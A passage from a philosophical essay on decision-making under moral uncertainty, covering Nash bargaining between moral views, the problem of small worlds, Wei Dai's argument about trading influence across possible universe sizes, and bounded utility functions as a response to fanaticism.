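Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when a theory with low credence wins outright. Here, u is the utopia and g is the gamble. If randomizing is allowed, she takes the gamble for certain when

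p/(1 − p) > [(B(u) − B(g))/(B(g) − B(d))] × [(L(g) − L(d))/(L(g) − L(u))]

With extinction as the disagreement point, the right-hand side is about 799, so her credence in the linear view would have to be almost 99.9%. The condition is much easier to meet if the disagreement point is far worse than both options on the bounded view but only slightly worse on the linear view.

This could happen if the bounded view has a ceiling but no floor. Suppose failing to agree would fill a hundred solar systems with suffering, which has a value of −100 on the bounded view and −10⁻⁸ on the linear view. The right-hand side falls to 0.008, and 1% credence in the linear view is enough for her to take the gamble for certain. The bounded view's delegates would lose so much by failing to agree that they will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of survival, although neither option involves any suffering.

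In bargaining between real groups, a threat could create a position like this. Forethought warns that one group might extort resources from another by threatening to do things the other considers terrible. When one person is weighing her own views, no other party is there to threaten her, so she has little reason to choose a disagreement point that resembles a threat. But she needs a principle for excluding it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether their condition holds in the real cases that worry people, partly because no choice of disagreement point is clearly best.

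Kaczmarek and colleagues are more confident that bargaining resists fanaticism. They describe a donor who is almost certain that she should give to a malaria charity, but has a tiny credence in a religion on which saving a soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life. Under MEC, the religion may determine where her money goes. Under bargaining, representatives who must all accept the outcome are unlikely to agree to something only one of them values. Kaczmarek and colleagues also point out that multiplying all of one theory's stakes by ten leaves the Nash solution unchanged.

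That second argument shows that a theory cannot gain influence by using a larger unit. It doesn't cover the case where the linear view's best prize, a cosmic future, grows relative to the utopia. If she cannot randomize and the disagreement point is extinction, the credence at which she takes the gamble falls from 29% when the cosmic future is 10¹⁰ times the size of the utopia to 13% when it is 10²² times the size. This version is fanatical in principle, though at 1% credence she would take the gamble only if the cosmic future were about 10²⁹⁰ times the size of the utopia. If she can randomize, her chance of taking the gamble at that credence stays close to 1%, however large the prize.

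### The problem of small worlds

The result of bargaining can also depend on which decisions are bargained over together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has two decisions to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She is equally torn between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each cell gives the value on the utilitarian theory first, then the value on the common-sense theory.

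| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two separate decisions, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one decision with four options, she should let the two die and fund work on extinction risk. She then follows each theory on the issue that is more important according to that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this dependence on how decisions are grouped the *problem of small worlds*. Nobody can plan a whole lifetime in a single decision, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. MEC avoids the problem as long as the decisions are separable according to every theory.

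The problem also affects the division of the universe. Suppose the delegates negotiate separately over each of ten billion solar systems, and the disagreement point in each negotiation is the worse result for each view. The linear view's delegates then win each system with a probability equal to the credence in their view, so if credence is split evenly, they end up with about half the systems instead of nearly all of them. The bounded view's delegates keep winning systems they barely value, because they can't concede one negotiation in return for a concession in another.

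Newberry and Ord face the same difficulty with the parliament. If it considers one small decision at a time, its choices can add up to a sequence that every theory ranks below some alternative. If it considers everything at once, nobody can work out what it would decide. They recommend using common sense about which decisions to put to it.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a more principled answer, which they call *decisionism*. A person's options are the plans she is capable of deciding on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should choose among them in a single decision, which is a sensible answer in her case. But with larger decisions, the appropriate outcome depends on how much someone can plan at once. A person who can think about only one solar system at a time would end up with a very different universe from someone who can consider them all.

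### Independence and the comparison with MEC

The Nash solution also violates independence, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. When credence in the linear view is about 29.3%, the utopia and the gamble have the same product, 0.001. Independence then implies that any lottery between the two is exactly as good as either. But a lottery with a 29% chance of the gamble has a product of about 0.06.

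This is also how bargaining can escape the argument from Harsanyi's theorem, which assumed that the person's own preferences satisfy expected utility theory. Maximizing the Nash product is the same as maximizing

p log[L(a) − L(d)] + (1 − p) log[B(a) − B(d)]

Because the logarithm rises more and more slowly, the rule favors options that give every view a reasonable gain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count the rule's violation of an expected utility axiom as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to MEC must violate at least one.

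They do object to the kind of caution it produces. Suppose a donor is torn between a poverty charity and an animal charity, and both of her moral theories treat value as linear in money. The Nash solution can recommend splitting the money in proportion to her credences, but a suitably weighted coin toss that sends everything to one charity scores just as well. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin toss.

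Bargaining and MEC perform similarly when a hopeless option becomes available. Adding such an option can reverse a choice under narrow normalization rules. Bargaining avoids this if the disagreement point stays where it was, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that MEC can avoid it too, by equalizing variance only over options that are not worse for every theory.

An earlier draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively concludes that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC, because of the coin toss and the problem of small worlds. It says that the best case against this conclusion concerns fanaticism. The final version (2024) calls it an open question which approach is better. In a 2019 forum thread, *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Wei Dai raised a different concern, that the earlier draft does not consider deals that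 depend on how large the universe turns out to be.

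## Trading influence across universes of different sizes

Wei Dai's concern about deals that depend on the size of the universe goes back to an argument from 2014. On a linear view, universes in which far more value is possible matter most. Before anyone knows how large our universe is, a linear view should therefore favor trading influence over small universes for more influence over vast ones. A view with modest aims should favor the trade too, since those aims can be achieved even in a small universe. If we then learn that our universe is small, the linear view's influence here has already been traded away.

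Dai illustrates this with two people. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about future welfare almost as much as present welfare. Eve is an egoist who discounts the future heavily. Both think there is a 50% chance that the universe can support only 10¹²⁰ computing operations and a 50% chance that it can support at least 3^^^3, a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. They agree that if the limit is 10¹²⁰, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, and if it is 3^^^3 or more, Eve will give Tom $100,000.

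Eve expects to gain $450,000 and Tom expects to lose the same amount. Tom accepts because he wants to spend money making a good long-term future more likely, and that future would be worth incomparably more in the vast universe. Assuming each dollar does equal good within a given universe, he should take the deal if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the vast universe as in the small one. Tom would now owe Eve his fortune, because current cosmology suggests a limit of around 10¹²⁰ operations.

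### Delegates in one mind

Dai then replaces Tom and Eve with delegates in a moral parliament. If the delegates had bargained when unlimited computation still seemed possible, those who cared most about very large futures would have traded away their votes in the kind of universe we seem to live in. Delegates who care little about such futures would now control the parliament. Dai still cared about losing a large future even when assuming a limit of 10¹²⁰ operations, and so found this conclusion hard to accept.

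In a note to Forethought's essay on eutopia, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention this reasoning as a way to resist their claim that more is at stake on the linear view. From a position of ignorance about the world, proponents of unbounded views would want most of their influence in worlds where people could create more value than is possible here, perhaps infinite value. Unbounded views should then have very little influence over what we do in this world.

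A post by Larks, cited in the note, applies the idea to people as well as universes. Suppose a person doesn't yet know how powerful she will be. Under a theory of moral rules, everyone's good behavior matters equally, while under a theory that adds up welfare, the behavior of people with more influence matters more. In Larks's example, the least influential 75% of people account for 75% of what matters on the first theory but only about 38% of expected impact on the second. A compromise between the theories could have her follow the rules if she turns out to be an ordinary person and maximize welfare if she becomes a leader.

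Larks has the theories bargain over universes instead, before any physics is known. Theories that add up welfare might then give up all their influence over finite worlds in exchange for control of infinite ones. Larks adds that a theory on which value grows exponentially with size would place even more value on the largest worlds, and might outbid the linear view for them.

### The price of influence

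How much the linear view gives up here depends on the terms of the deal. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which considers deals people might make before advanced AI transforms the economy, works through a similar trade. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that resources can do 100 times as much moral good as usual. Ben values resources equally whether or not this is true. Each will have 50 units in either case. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units in the high-stakes case in exchange for 6 of hers in the ordinary case. The expected good from Ava's resources rises from 545 to about 1,040, while Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4.

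Ava still has 44 of the 100 units in the ordinary case. The high-stakes case is unlikely, so Ben asks her to give up only a few units in return.

The same calculation works inside one mind. Let p be credence in the linear view and q the probability, before the evidence, that the universe is vast. Suppose each view starts with influence in proportion to credence, and the bounded view values influence equally in both kinds of universe. At the lowest price the bounded view would accept, the linear view can buy all the influence in the vast universe and keep a share of

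(p − q)/(1 − q)

in the small one, provided that p is greater than q. Otherwise it spends everything it has here. Larks makes a similar comparison, between the weight of the theories that add up welfare and the prior probability of an infinite universe that we can influence.

The table applies this to someone with 60% credence in the linear view. It scales both views to the same range within our universe, then averages them, using the remaining influence as the linear view's weight. As before, 10²² star systems are within reach, and the saturation scale is one system.

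| Prior probability of a vast universe | Linear view's remaining influence here | Star systems needed for a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
| 10% | 56% | 10²¹ |
| 25% | 47% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 20% | 1 |
| 60% or more | 0% | 0.69 |

When the prior probability of a vast universe is above 20%, the linear view's influence falls below one half, and the requirement drops sharply. A common-sense utopia is then close to mostly great, or better, even though the person's credence in the linear view hasn't changed.

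These are the best terms the linear view could get. The bounded view could also drive a hard bargain, as Eve does, since the linear view would give up all its influence here for even a little more in a vast universe. The Nash solution gives this result if the vast universe matters enough to the linear view. Suppose credence is even, each view keeps its original share if they fail to agree, and the prior probability of a vast universe is one in a million. The linear view then gives up everything here once it values influence in the vast universe more than about two million times as much as influence here. The ratio of 3^^^3 to 10¹²⁰ is far larger.

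Trade can increase the linear view's expected achievement by only a limited amount, however much is at stake in the vast universe. Forethought shows that someone in Ava's position, trading in a large market, can multiply her expected impact by at most 1/q, where q is the probability that the stakes are high. If that probability is one in ten, she can gain at most a factor of ten, even if resources would do 10¹⁰⁰ times as much good when the stakes are high.

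### Views that would keep their influence here

Eve always wants more money, but a bounded view may have no use for some of what the linear view can offer. When the two views can divide a universe's resources, a view with a low ceiling needs only a tiny share and has little reason to trade for the rest. The linear view could therefore keep nearly all of our universe and still obtain nearly all of a vast one. Dai's conclusion is more plausible for choices that cannot be divided, such as one between a guaranteed utopia and a gamble on a cosmic future, because the bounded view then gains from every vote it receives in trade.

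Even after the strictly linear view had traded away its influence in our universe, other views might still require a large future here. Consider a bounded view whose saturation scale equals all the resources within our reach. On this view, a vast universe is worth only about 1.6 times as much as ours, so it would be a good deal to trade influence there to the linear view for influence here. But a mostly-great future would still require 38% of the resources within reach. Someone with substantial credence in such a view would therefore remain fussy about scale after the trade.

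Dai guessed that more than 80% of the delegates who care about wasting cosmic resources would want to leave, because they would consider a universe capable of 10^(10¹²⁰) operations at least 100 times as valuable as one capable of 10¹²⁰. Another participant in the discussion put the figure at 50% or 60%, and argued that the remaining delegates would still give our universe considerable weight.

### Deals before the evidence

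Dai's argument depends on a time, real or imagined, before the views' delegates learned how large the universe is. Tom and Eve actually make an agreement, but most people had no internal parliament when cosmology was less settled, and Dai's own delegates, as Dai acknowledges, may never have made such a deal. One could still reach the conclusion by appealing to *updateless decision theory*, which recommends following the plan that would have looked best before one saw the evidence. Dai is cautious about this step because the theory may be wrong and nobody knows exactly what it implies for humans.

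It is also unclear how much someone should know when making an imagined deal. A person who knows some physics may give vast universes a low probability, but one who knows none has little basis for any figure. In the table, the difference between 10% and 25% can determine whether a single solar system is nearly enough. Physical limits on how much value anyone can affect don't settle the matter, because the evidence for them becomes available only after the deal.

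The argument also requires a real chance that we could influence a vast universe. Infinite space wouldn't be enough, because accelerating expansion would still keep almost all of it out of reach. But cosmology remains uncertain, so the delegates could start making deals today. Such deals don't depend on an imaginary past agreement, and they don't reduce the linear view's influence until new evidence arrives.

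One commenter on Dai's post objected that a parliament should make conditional deals, which specify where resources will go depending on what people discover, rather than redistribute power unconditionally. A reply explained why the delegates might still agree to Dai's deal. Eve's delegates want Tom's to have less power whatever happens, and Tom's will accept less power in a small universe to get more in a vast one. Both sides therefore support an agreement that weakens Tom's delegates if the universe proves small.

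In *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, John Maxwell suggests fixing one discount rate for every delegate, or separating discounting from the choice between altruism and egoism. This would remove one difference between Tom and Eve, but, as Maxwell suspects, similar problems can still arise. A linear and a bounded view with the same discount rate can differ on how much more a vast universe matters than a small one.

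### Keeping the bargain

People also learn about ethics over time. Suppose someone has 10% credence in the linear view when the delegates make their deal, and later reaches 90%. If the deal still binds her, she must largely ignore the view she now finds most plausible. One commenter suggested that the delegates could agree on a plan with a branch for every way her credences might change, with each branch weighted by its probability. The commenter admitted this would be messy but thought it was probably better than bargaining over one decision at a time, which misses beneficial trades between earlier and later choices.

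Another proposal in a later discussion is to enforce only the contracts that the delegates would have made earlier if they had known today's evidence. This prevents old evidence from controlling present decisions, but it also prevents most trades, because delegates who already knew that the universe was small would have had nothing to exchange. The same rule would cancel a home insurance policy as soon as the house burned down, since no insurer would have sold the policy knowing about the fire.

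A narrower rule would cancel only deals that were unwise when the delegates made them. Forethought draws this distinction for agreements between people. Regretting a fair wager after losing it is different from discovering that you misunderstood what you were giving up. Courts already release people from some contracts on grounds such as duress or mistake, and Forethought suggests that broader grounds might suit early deals with very high stakes. This rule could release a linear view's delegate who had badly misjudged the available evidence, but would not release one who had assessed the odds sensibly and then turned out to live in a small universe.

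A person may also be unable to carry out both sides of the bargain. If the universe turned out to be vast, the bargain would require her to put much more effort into the linear view's goals. But as a commenter pointed out, people who make huge sacrifices for long-term goals may become less productive, sometimes for years. If so, she could not carry out the bounded view's side of the bargain, and the bargain would not require her to favor the bounded view in a small universe. This is a good reason to doubt deals that demand a complete change of life, but a weaker reason to doubt deals about money, which a person can redirect without exhausting herself.

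The same commenter argued that ordinary updating makes the deals unnecessary. A philanthropist who divides her money equally between short-term and long-term causes should move some of it to long-term causes on learning that the universe is vast, because those causes now offer more. If the universe is small, she should move money the other way. But ordinary updating may shift her giving much less than Dai's deal would. If the two views agree on the value of the first small unit of good, a weighted average of them will still follow the linear view in choices about a large future, even in a universe as small as ours.

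### The cost of forbidding trades

One could avoid Dai's conclusion by forbidding delegates to trade across possible universes. But Dai points out that this can leave a person following a plan that all her moral views rank below the same alternative. For example, if Ava and Ben were two views in one mind, keeping 50 units each in both cases would be worse on both views than trading. Gustafsson makes a similar objection to rules that avoid intertheoretic comparisons. Allowing the trades avoids this problem, but the linear view may then lose its influence in our universe.

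The two views agree on the deal only before the evidence arrives. Once the person knows that the universe is small, breaking the deal is better on the linear view and enforcing it is better on the bounded view. If she decides afresh at that point, neither choice is worse on both views. She can therefore reject the deal if she thinks that agreement between moral views matters only for the acts open to her now. But she then has to accept that her choices over time may form a plan that all her views would have ranked below another at the start.

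Dai also considers that there may be no fact about how people should act under moral uncertainty. An ideal version of a person would presumably have resolved the uncertainty, and would just say which morality to follow. A commenter answered that people who don't understand decision theory can still sensibly follow rules of thumb from people who understand it and share their aims.

In the 2019 thread, Dai calls this a central open problem for moral uncertainty in general and says a version of it affects MEC. Equalizing variance over a prior that includes vast universes can have a similar effect without any bargaining.

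### Value beyond our universe

Dai's 2018 post *Beyond Astronomical Waste* accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument from trade, and suggests looking for ways to affect universes larger than our own. If we live in a simulation, for example, our descendants might escape into the universe that runs it by exploiting a flaw in the computer, or the simulators might let them out. Beings in a richer universe might also base their actions on predictions of our decisions, which would give us some influence there without leaving our own.

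If any of this is possible, a universe with room for only 10¹²⁰ operations could still offer access to far more value. On the linear view, there would then be good reason to keep control of any resources here that could affect larger universes, even when trading away influence over everything else. This might make little difference to what the linear view recommends in the near term. One participant in a discussion of the post argued that even someone who cared overwhelmingly about infinite universes should probably start by securing the resources of this one, which a later civilization could use for trade or for finding ways to influence other universes.

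Dai thinks such a civilization could easily waste the opportunity through a philosophical mistake, because it would get no empirical feedback on many of the relevant questions. Dai therefore prioritizes improving humanity's philosophical competence, partly by building AI systems that can help people correct their errors. Dai is unsure whether the search for larger universes is a form of Pascal's Mugging, but recommends getting into a position to find out before acting on it.

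## Bounding the decision rule instead of the value

Normalization, bargaining and trade all change how much influence the linear view has. A person could instead accept linear value but be cautious about risk. She would agree that a billion flourishing star systems are a billion times as good as one, but still refuse to gamble the one for a small chance of the billion.

Suppose she can have the common-sense utopia for certain, or a 10% chance of a cosmic future that is a billion times better, with extinction otherwise. Let x be the value of an outcome, with the utopia at 1. The gamble's expected value is 100 million. But she doesn't maximize expected value. She first converts value into *utility*, a number she uses only for weighing risks, and then maximizes its expectation:

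u(x) = 1 − exp(−x)

| Outcome | Value | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia | 1 | 0.63 |
| Cosmic future | 1 billion | 1 |

The utopia has a utility of 0.63 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.1, so she keeps the utopia. She would take the gamble only if the chance of the cosmic future were above 63%. If the curve flattened later, at a saturation scale of ten utopias, she would accept the 10% chance. She would refuse the 0.001% chance from the opening example only if her saturation scale were below about 100,000 utopias.

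This hybrid is consistent with expected utility theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a total utilitarian can use any utility function that increases with total welfare, so twice the welfare need not have twice the utility. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, calls the combination of total utilitarianism and a bounded utility function *Bounded Expected Totalism*.

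Besides dislike of long shots, the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions give another reason to adopt the hybrid. If utility had no upper limit, some St Petersburg gamble would have infinite expected utility, and even the slightest chance of playing it would be better than a modest good for certain. That violates continuity, one of those conditions. Someone who applies the conditions to gambles with infinitely many outcomes therefore needs a bounded utility function, even if she thinks value is linear.

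Other kinds of caution are less effective. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which Baker considers, a cautious person shrinks the probabilities of better results instead of their values. If she squares the probabilities, a 10% chance counts as 1%, but the cosmic future still contributes 10 million utopias. She can avoid fanaticism by rounding small enough probabilities down to zero, but then she might treat a gamble that almost certainly wins a penny but carries a tiny chance of doom as a sure penny.

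### Where to put the bound

Someone unsure whether the linear or the bounded view is right could apply the curve at several points in her calculation. Suppose the first small unit of good has the same value on both views, and she again chooses between the utopia and the 10% chance.

| What she bounds | Choice at 1% credence in the linear view | Choice if certain of the linear view |
|---|---|---|
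| Nothing | Gamble | Gamble |
| The value of each outcome on each view | Utopia | Utopia |
| Each view's overall rating of an option | Utopia | Gamble |
| The final weighted average | Gamble | Gamble |

Bounding the final average changes nothing, because an increasing function preserves the order of the options.

Baker discusses the version in the third row, in which a person applies the curve to each theory's choiceworthiness before averaging. In Baker's example, the person has 99.999% credence in a moderate theory that rates two acts at 10 and 5, and the rest in a fanatical theory that rates them at 5 and a million. Without the curve, the second act has the higher expected choiceworthiness, about 15 against 10. With a curve that has a ceiling of 100, the fanatical theory can add at most 0.001 to either act's average, and the first act scores higher, about 9.97 against 5.

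The ceiling must be low enough to keep the linear view from determining the choice, because a theory can contribute as much as its credence multiplied by the ceiling. In the choice between the utopia and the 10% chance, a ceiling of 100 lets the linear view add 1 to the gamble at 1% credence. That is more than the utopia's total of 0.64, so the linear view still determines the choice. With a ceiling of 10, the linear view can add at most 0.1 and no longer determines the choice.

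A low ceiling can obscure real differences in stakes. Baker describes a choice in which 100,000 is at stake on a theory with 49% credence and 10,000 is at stake on a theory with 51% credence. The first theory seems to deserve priority. With a ceiling of 100, both stakes become practically 100, so the slightly more probable theory determines the choice.

The third row also doesn't make the linear view itself more cautious. The linear view's rating of the gamble is already an expected value, 100 million, and no increasing function can bring that below its rating of the utopia. In the example, she takes the gamble once her credence in the linear view is above about 50%. Kosonen distinguishes similar versions for a person certain of total utilitarianism: an *ex post* version, which applies the curve to each possible outcome, and an *ex ante* version, which applies it to expected well-being. The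 ex ante version still violates continuity, because any chance of a St Petersburg gamble, however small, has the maximum utility.

Bounding only some of the theories offers even less protection. Suppose she has 99% credence in a theory that evaluates options with the cautious curve and 1% in the ordinary risk-neutral linear view. If she averages their ratings directly, the utopia scores 0.64 and the gamble scores about a million, because the cautious curve doesn't limit the linear view's ratings.

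### Two readings of the target

What the hybrid implies about mostly-great futures depends on what the utility function is for.

The bound might apply only to the decision rule. Value is then still linear, so a mostly-great future still has to make good use of half the resources within reach, and near-best futures are as rare as on any other linear view. But the cautious person's priorities change. For her, moving from extinction to a solar-system utopia adds 0.63 to utility, and moving from the utopia to the cosmic future adds only 0.37. Shifting one percentage point of probability from extinction to the utopia is therefore worth as much to her as shifting 1.7 percentage points from the utopia to the cosmic future. For someone who maximizes expected value, the second kind of shift is a billion times as important as the first, per percentage point. The cautious person can agree that a solar-system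 utopia would lose nearly everything of value and still make securing one her first priority.

Forethought's essay on eutopia allows a linear view of value to be combined with a ban on fanatical gambles. A duty not to risk other people's lives could justify the ban, but it would be harder to justify for someone whose only aim is to bring about as much good as possible.

The function might instead determine which prospects are better. Trade-offs between gambles define the value of a future, so the utopia is then worth 0.63 and counts as mostly great. Only 0.69 star systems are needed to reach the halfway mark. On this reading, the hybrid is a bounded view, and the target is as wide as on any other bounded view with the same curve.

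Russell warns that bounding the decision rule is hard to separate from bounding the value, because separating them requires a measure, independent of gambles, of how much better one outcome is than another. Kosonen discusses John Broome's suggestion that there may be no such measure. Calling two differences in a person's good equal might just mean that they count equally when we weigh uncertain prospects. If the same is true of whole futures, "a billion times better" cannot describe the cosmic future in the example.

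A defender of the hybrid could answer by adding up the value of the parts. If a billion star systems are equally good and none affects the value of another, their total value is a billion times the value of one. People drawn to the linear view usually have roughly this in mind, so the first reading makes sense for them. But they then need a different definition of a mostly-great future, since the one based on gambles gives the second reading.

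A person who uses the same curve on either reading makes the same choices, so she can decide how to act without deciding whether the utopia achieves 63% of what was possible or a billionth of it.

### Better for no one and worse for some

Kosonen shows that Bounded Expected Totalism violates *ex ante Pareto*, the principle that one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

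The basic problem is that the curve makes it better to spread good fortune across different possibilities. In one of Kosonen's cases, Alice and Bob each have an even chance of a good life. In the first arrangement, either both get a good life or neither does. In the second, exactly one of them does. Each person's chances are the same in both arrangements, but the hybrid ranks the second higher.

We can make the case worse by lowering the chances. Suppose the people of two star systems will have either flourishing or neutral lives, and one flourishing system has a value of 1.

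| Plan | Both systems flourish | Exactly one flourishes | Neither flourishes | Chance for each system | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.43 |
| Separate fates | 0% | 70% | 30% | 35% | 0.44 |

The hybrid recommends separate fates, which cut each person's chance of a flourishing life from 50% to 35%. Individual caution can't justify this, since each person has a smaller chance of the same good.

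On the linear view, losing both systems is exactly twice as bad as losing one, so the recommendation can't be defended by saying that losing both would be especially terrible. Someone who finds this defense convincing probably doesn't accept linear value.

Kosonen also proves that no other curve removes the conflict, as long as utility has both a ceiling and a floor. Suppose a coin toss would either raise or lower Alice's well-being by a fixed amount. If the toss were at least as good overall as leaving her alone, no matter how much well-being the rest of the world contained, then each increase of that amount in the total would add at least as much utility as the one before, and utility would have no ceiling. If leaving her alone were always at least as good, utility would have no floor. The hybrid's ranking of the two options must therefore depend on everyone else's well-being, even though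 whether the toss is good for Alice depends only on her own life.

This result also weakens the case for the linear view that rests on Harsanyi's theorem. Many utilitarians consider the theorem, in its original form about people, one of the best arguments for their theory, but anyone who adopts the hybrid has to reject its Pareto premise. She can still believe that value is linear because distant lives don't reduce the value of nearby ones, but she needs to explain why reducing risk to the total matters more than doing what is in everyone's interest.

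Kosonen doesn't treat this as a reason to prefer ignoring tiny probabilities, because that approach violates the same principle.

### Caution near the ceiling

The hybrid is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, and it allows less risk the better off a civilization already is. On the exponential curve, a civilization with a hundred flourishing star systems should refuse even a one-in-10⁴³ risk of extinction, however much it could gain. Someone who thinks value itself is bounded can say that such a civilization has almost nothing left to gain. But on the hybrid, a billion systems would be 10 million times as good as a hundred.

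A curve that flattens more slowly makes the caution less extreme. With u(x) = x/(x + 1), the civilization with a hundred systems would accept an extinction risk of up to about 1% for a large enough prize.

If utility also has a floor, the agent becomes risk-seeking among very bad outcomes. Suppose that one star system full of suffering has a utility of −0.63 and the floor is −1. She should then accept a 50% chance of a billion such systems rather than the certainty of one. Removing the floor avoids this choice, but tiny risks of enormous suffering could then dominate her decisions.

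Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximize expected value consistently across a long series of decisions. For example, suppose someone who uses the slower curve will make a hundred independent choices between one star system for certain and a 10% chance of a thousand. If she considers one choice by itself, she takes the sure system, which has a utility of 0.5 compared with 0.1 for the gamble. If she considers the whole series, always gambling has an expected utility of 0.9999, and always playing safe has 0.99. (Someone who uses the exponential curve would still play safe, because there is about a one-in-38,000 chance that every gamble fails.)

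The argument is strongest for choices whose losses can average out, such as a long series of donations. It is weaker when losing means extinction, because no later gambles can make up for the loss.

With the slower curve, the decision also depends on what exists elsewhere. In the original choice, someone who uses this curve keeps the utopia if the rest of the universe is empty. But if nine flourishing systems already exist beyond our reach and count towards the total, the utopia's utility is 0.909 and the gamble's is 0.910, so she gambles with humanity's survival.

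A fixed background makes no difference on the exponential curve, but an uncertain one can. In Kosonen's example, Alice is offered a coin-flip gamble that is good for her. Whether or not she takes it, other people will have very good lives only if the coin lands the way that benefits her. Suppose, for instance, that her well-being starts at 1, heads adds 2 and tails subtracts 0.2. If she were alone, heads would add 0.32 to utility and tails would subtract 0.08. If the others' well-being will total 5 on heads and zero on tails, her gain on heads adds only 0.002, while her loss on tails still subtracts 0.08. The gamble is then worse overall than declining it, though her own prospects are the same and the gamble doesn't affect anyone else.

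She could remove the background by applying the curve only to the difference she makes. She could then choose a stochastically dominated option, as she could with a bound on humanity's difference.

### Small shifts in probability

So far we have applied the hybrid to choices between a sure thing and a long shot. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that most real choices are different. A voter's candidate has some chance of winning even without her vote, and her vote raises that chance slightly. Work on extinction risk likewise slightly changes the probability of survival.

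In these cases, a bounded utility function can produce choices that look more fanatical than those of an expected value maximizer. Suppose humanity has a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction and will otherwise have the cosmic future. We can either eliminate the risk or create one extra utopia, which will exist whatever happens to humanity.

| | Gain in expected value | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|
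| Eliminate the risk | 0.001 | 1 trillionth |
| Create the extra utopia | 1 | 0.63 trillionths |

A person who maximizes expected value would create the utopia, but a person following the hybrid would give it up for a one-in-a-trillion change in probability. If the cosmic future arrives, one more star system adds almost nothing to utility, so the extra utopia matters only if extinction occurs, which is almost impossible.

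People who dislike fanaticism might want a stronger rule. It would say that for some improvement and some small probability, a sure improvement is always better than shifting that probability or less from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney proves that this rule conflicts with three modest principles:

- Every outcome could be at least slightly better.
- A better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain.
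- Strict preferences never form a cycle.

A small example shows why. The numbers count flourishing star systems in three equally likely states of the world.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step down the table adds one system in every state and then removes four from one state. If one-third counted as a small probability, the rule would favor every step, yet the last prospect is worse than the first in every state. The same problem arises for a smaller probability, such as one in a million, if we use a million states and larger losses.

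Tarsney considers several responses. A person could make utility flat above some level, such as a trillion long and happy lives. She would then be indifferent between reaching that level and doing far better, even if both were certain, which Tarsney finds implausible. She could instead ignore the best and worst 0.01% of each prospect's possibilities, but that doesn't help when the probability of extinction is near 50%, because the small change lies in the middle of the range. A more elaborate form of discounting satisfies the strong rule but allows cycles. If it ignores probability differences below 10⁻¹⁵, the cycles have at least 10¹⁵ steps, which makes them hard to exploit but no more coherent.

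Tarsney instead recommends allowing incomplete preferences, which are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. A person may begin with no preference between neighboring prospects in the table and treat each choice as settling her preference between the two. If she trades A for B and then B for C, she comes to regard C as at least as good as A. A is better than D, so she refuses to trade C for D.

This avoids both the cycle and a sure loss, but it gives up completeness, which the definition of a mostly-great future requires. She may think a guaranteed utopia is neither better nor worse than a 10% chance of the cosmic future, and think the same of a 60% chance. We then can't give a single number for how much of the best feasible value the utopia achieves.

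### Unsure about the rule itself

Baker further objects that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure how much caution is appropriate. Such a person might have some credence in MEC and some in maximizing the expectation of a bounded function of choiceworthiness. Baker calls the strength of reason to choose an option, according to such a rule, its *meta-choiceworthiness*.

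If she averages across the rules, swamping can return. In our example, a person certain of the linear view rates the gamble at 100 million and the utopia at 1 under the risk-neutral rule, and at 0.1 and 0.63 under the cautious rule. With 1% credence in risk neutrality, the gamble scores about a million on average and the utopia about 0.64. She should keep the utopia only if her credence in risk neutrality is below about five in a billion. If some theory offers an infinite payoff, any positive credence in the risk-neutral rule gives the gamble an infinite score.

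These averages require a common unit for the two rules, just as earlier averages did for moral views. If we instead set the unit so that the distance from extinction to the cosmic future is the same under both rules, the utopia is better unless credence in risk neutrality is above about 84%. Baker acknowledges that comparisons between rules are open to question, and says we don't yet have a theory of how to choose under this kind of uncertainty. The regress therefore doesn't prove that a cautious person must gamble, but anyone who adopts a cautious rule, is unsure of it, and averages over the alternatives still faces the problem of units.

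She could put another bound on the second average, but she can be unsure about that bound too. Even if she were sure that some caution is right, she would still have to choose a ceiling. If she averages over possible ceilings, the highest ones can dominate unless her credence in them falls quickly. The same problem arises when she is unsure where value levels off.

Baker suggests that we could stop the regress by denying that any further norm governs uncertainty about decision rules. On this *hard externalist* view, a person should follow the correct decision theory, whether or not she knows which it is. If the correct theory is cautious, she should keep the utopia even if she has doubts about caution.

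To defend the hybrid this way, she must also hold that choice under moral uncertainty is a matter of practical rationality, that the same decision theory covers moral and factual uncertainty, and that this theory isn't fanatical. She must also reject hard externalism about morality, which implies that she should simply follow the true moral theory and so needs no rule for combining the linear and bounded views. Baker leaves open whether this combination is defensible. A defender has to explain why uncertainty about ethics should affect what a person does but uncertainty about risk should not.

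## Rules that do not add the views together

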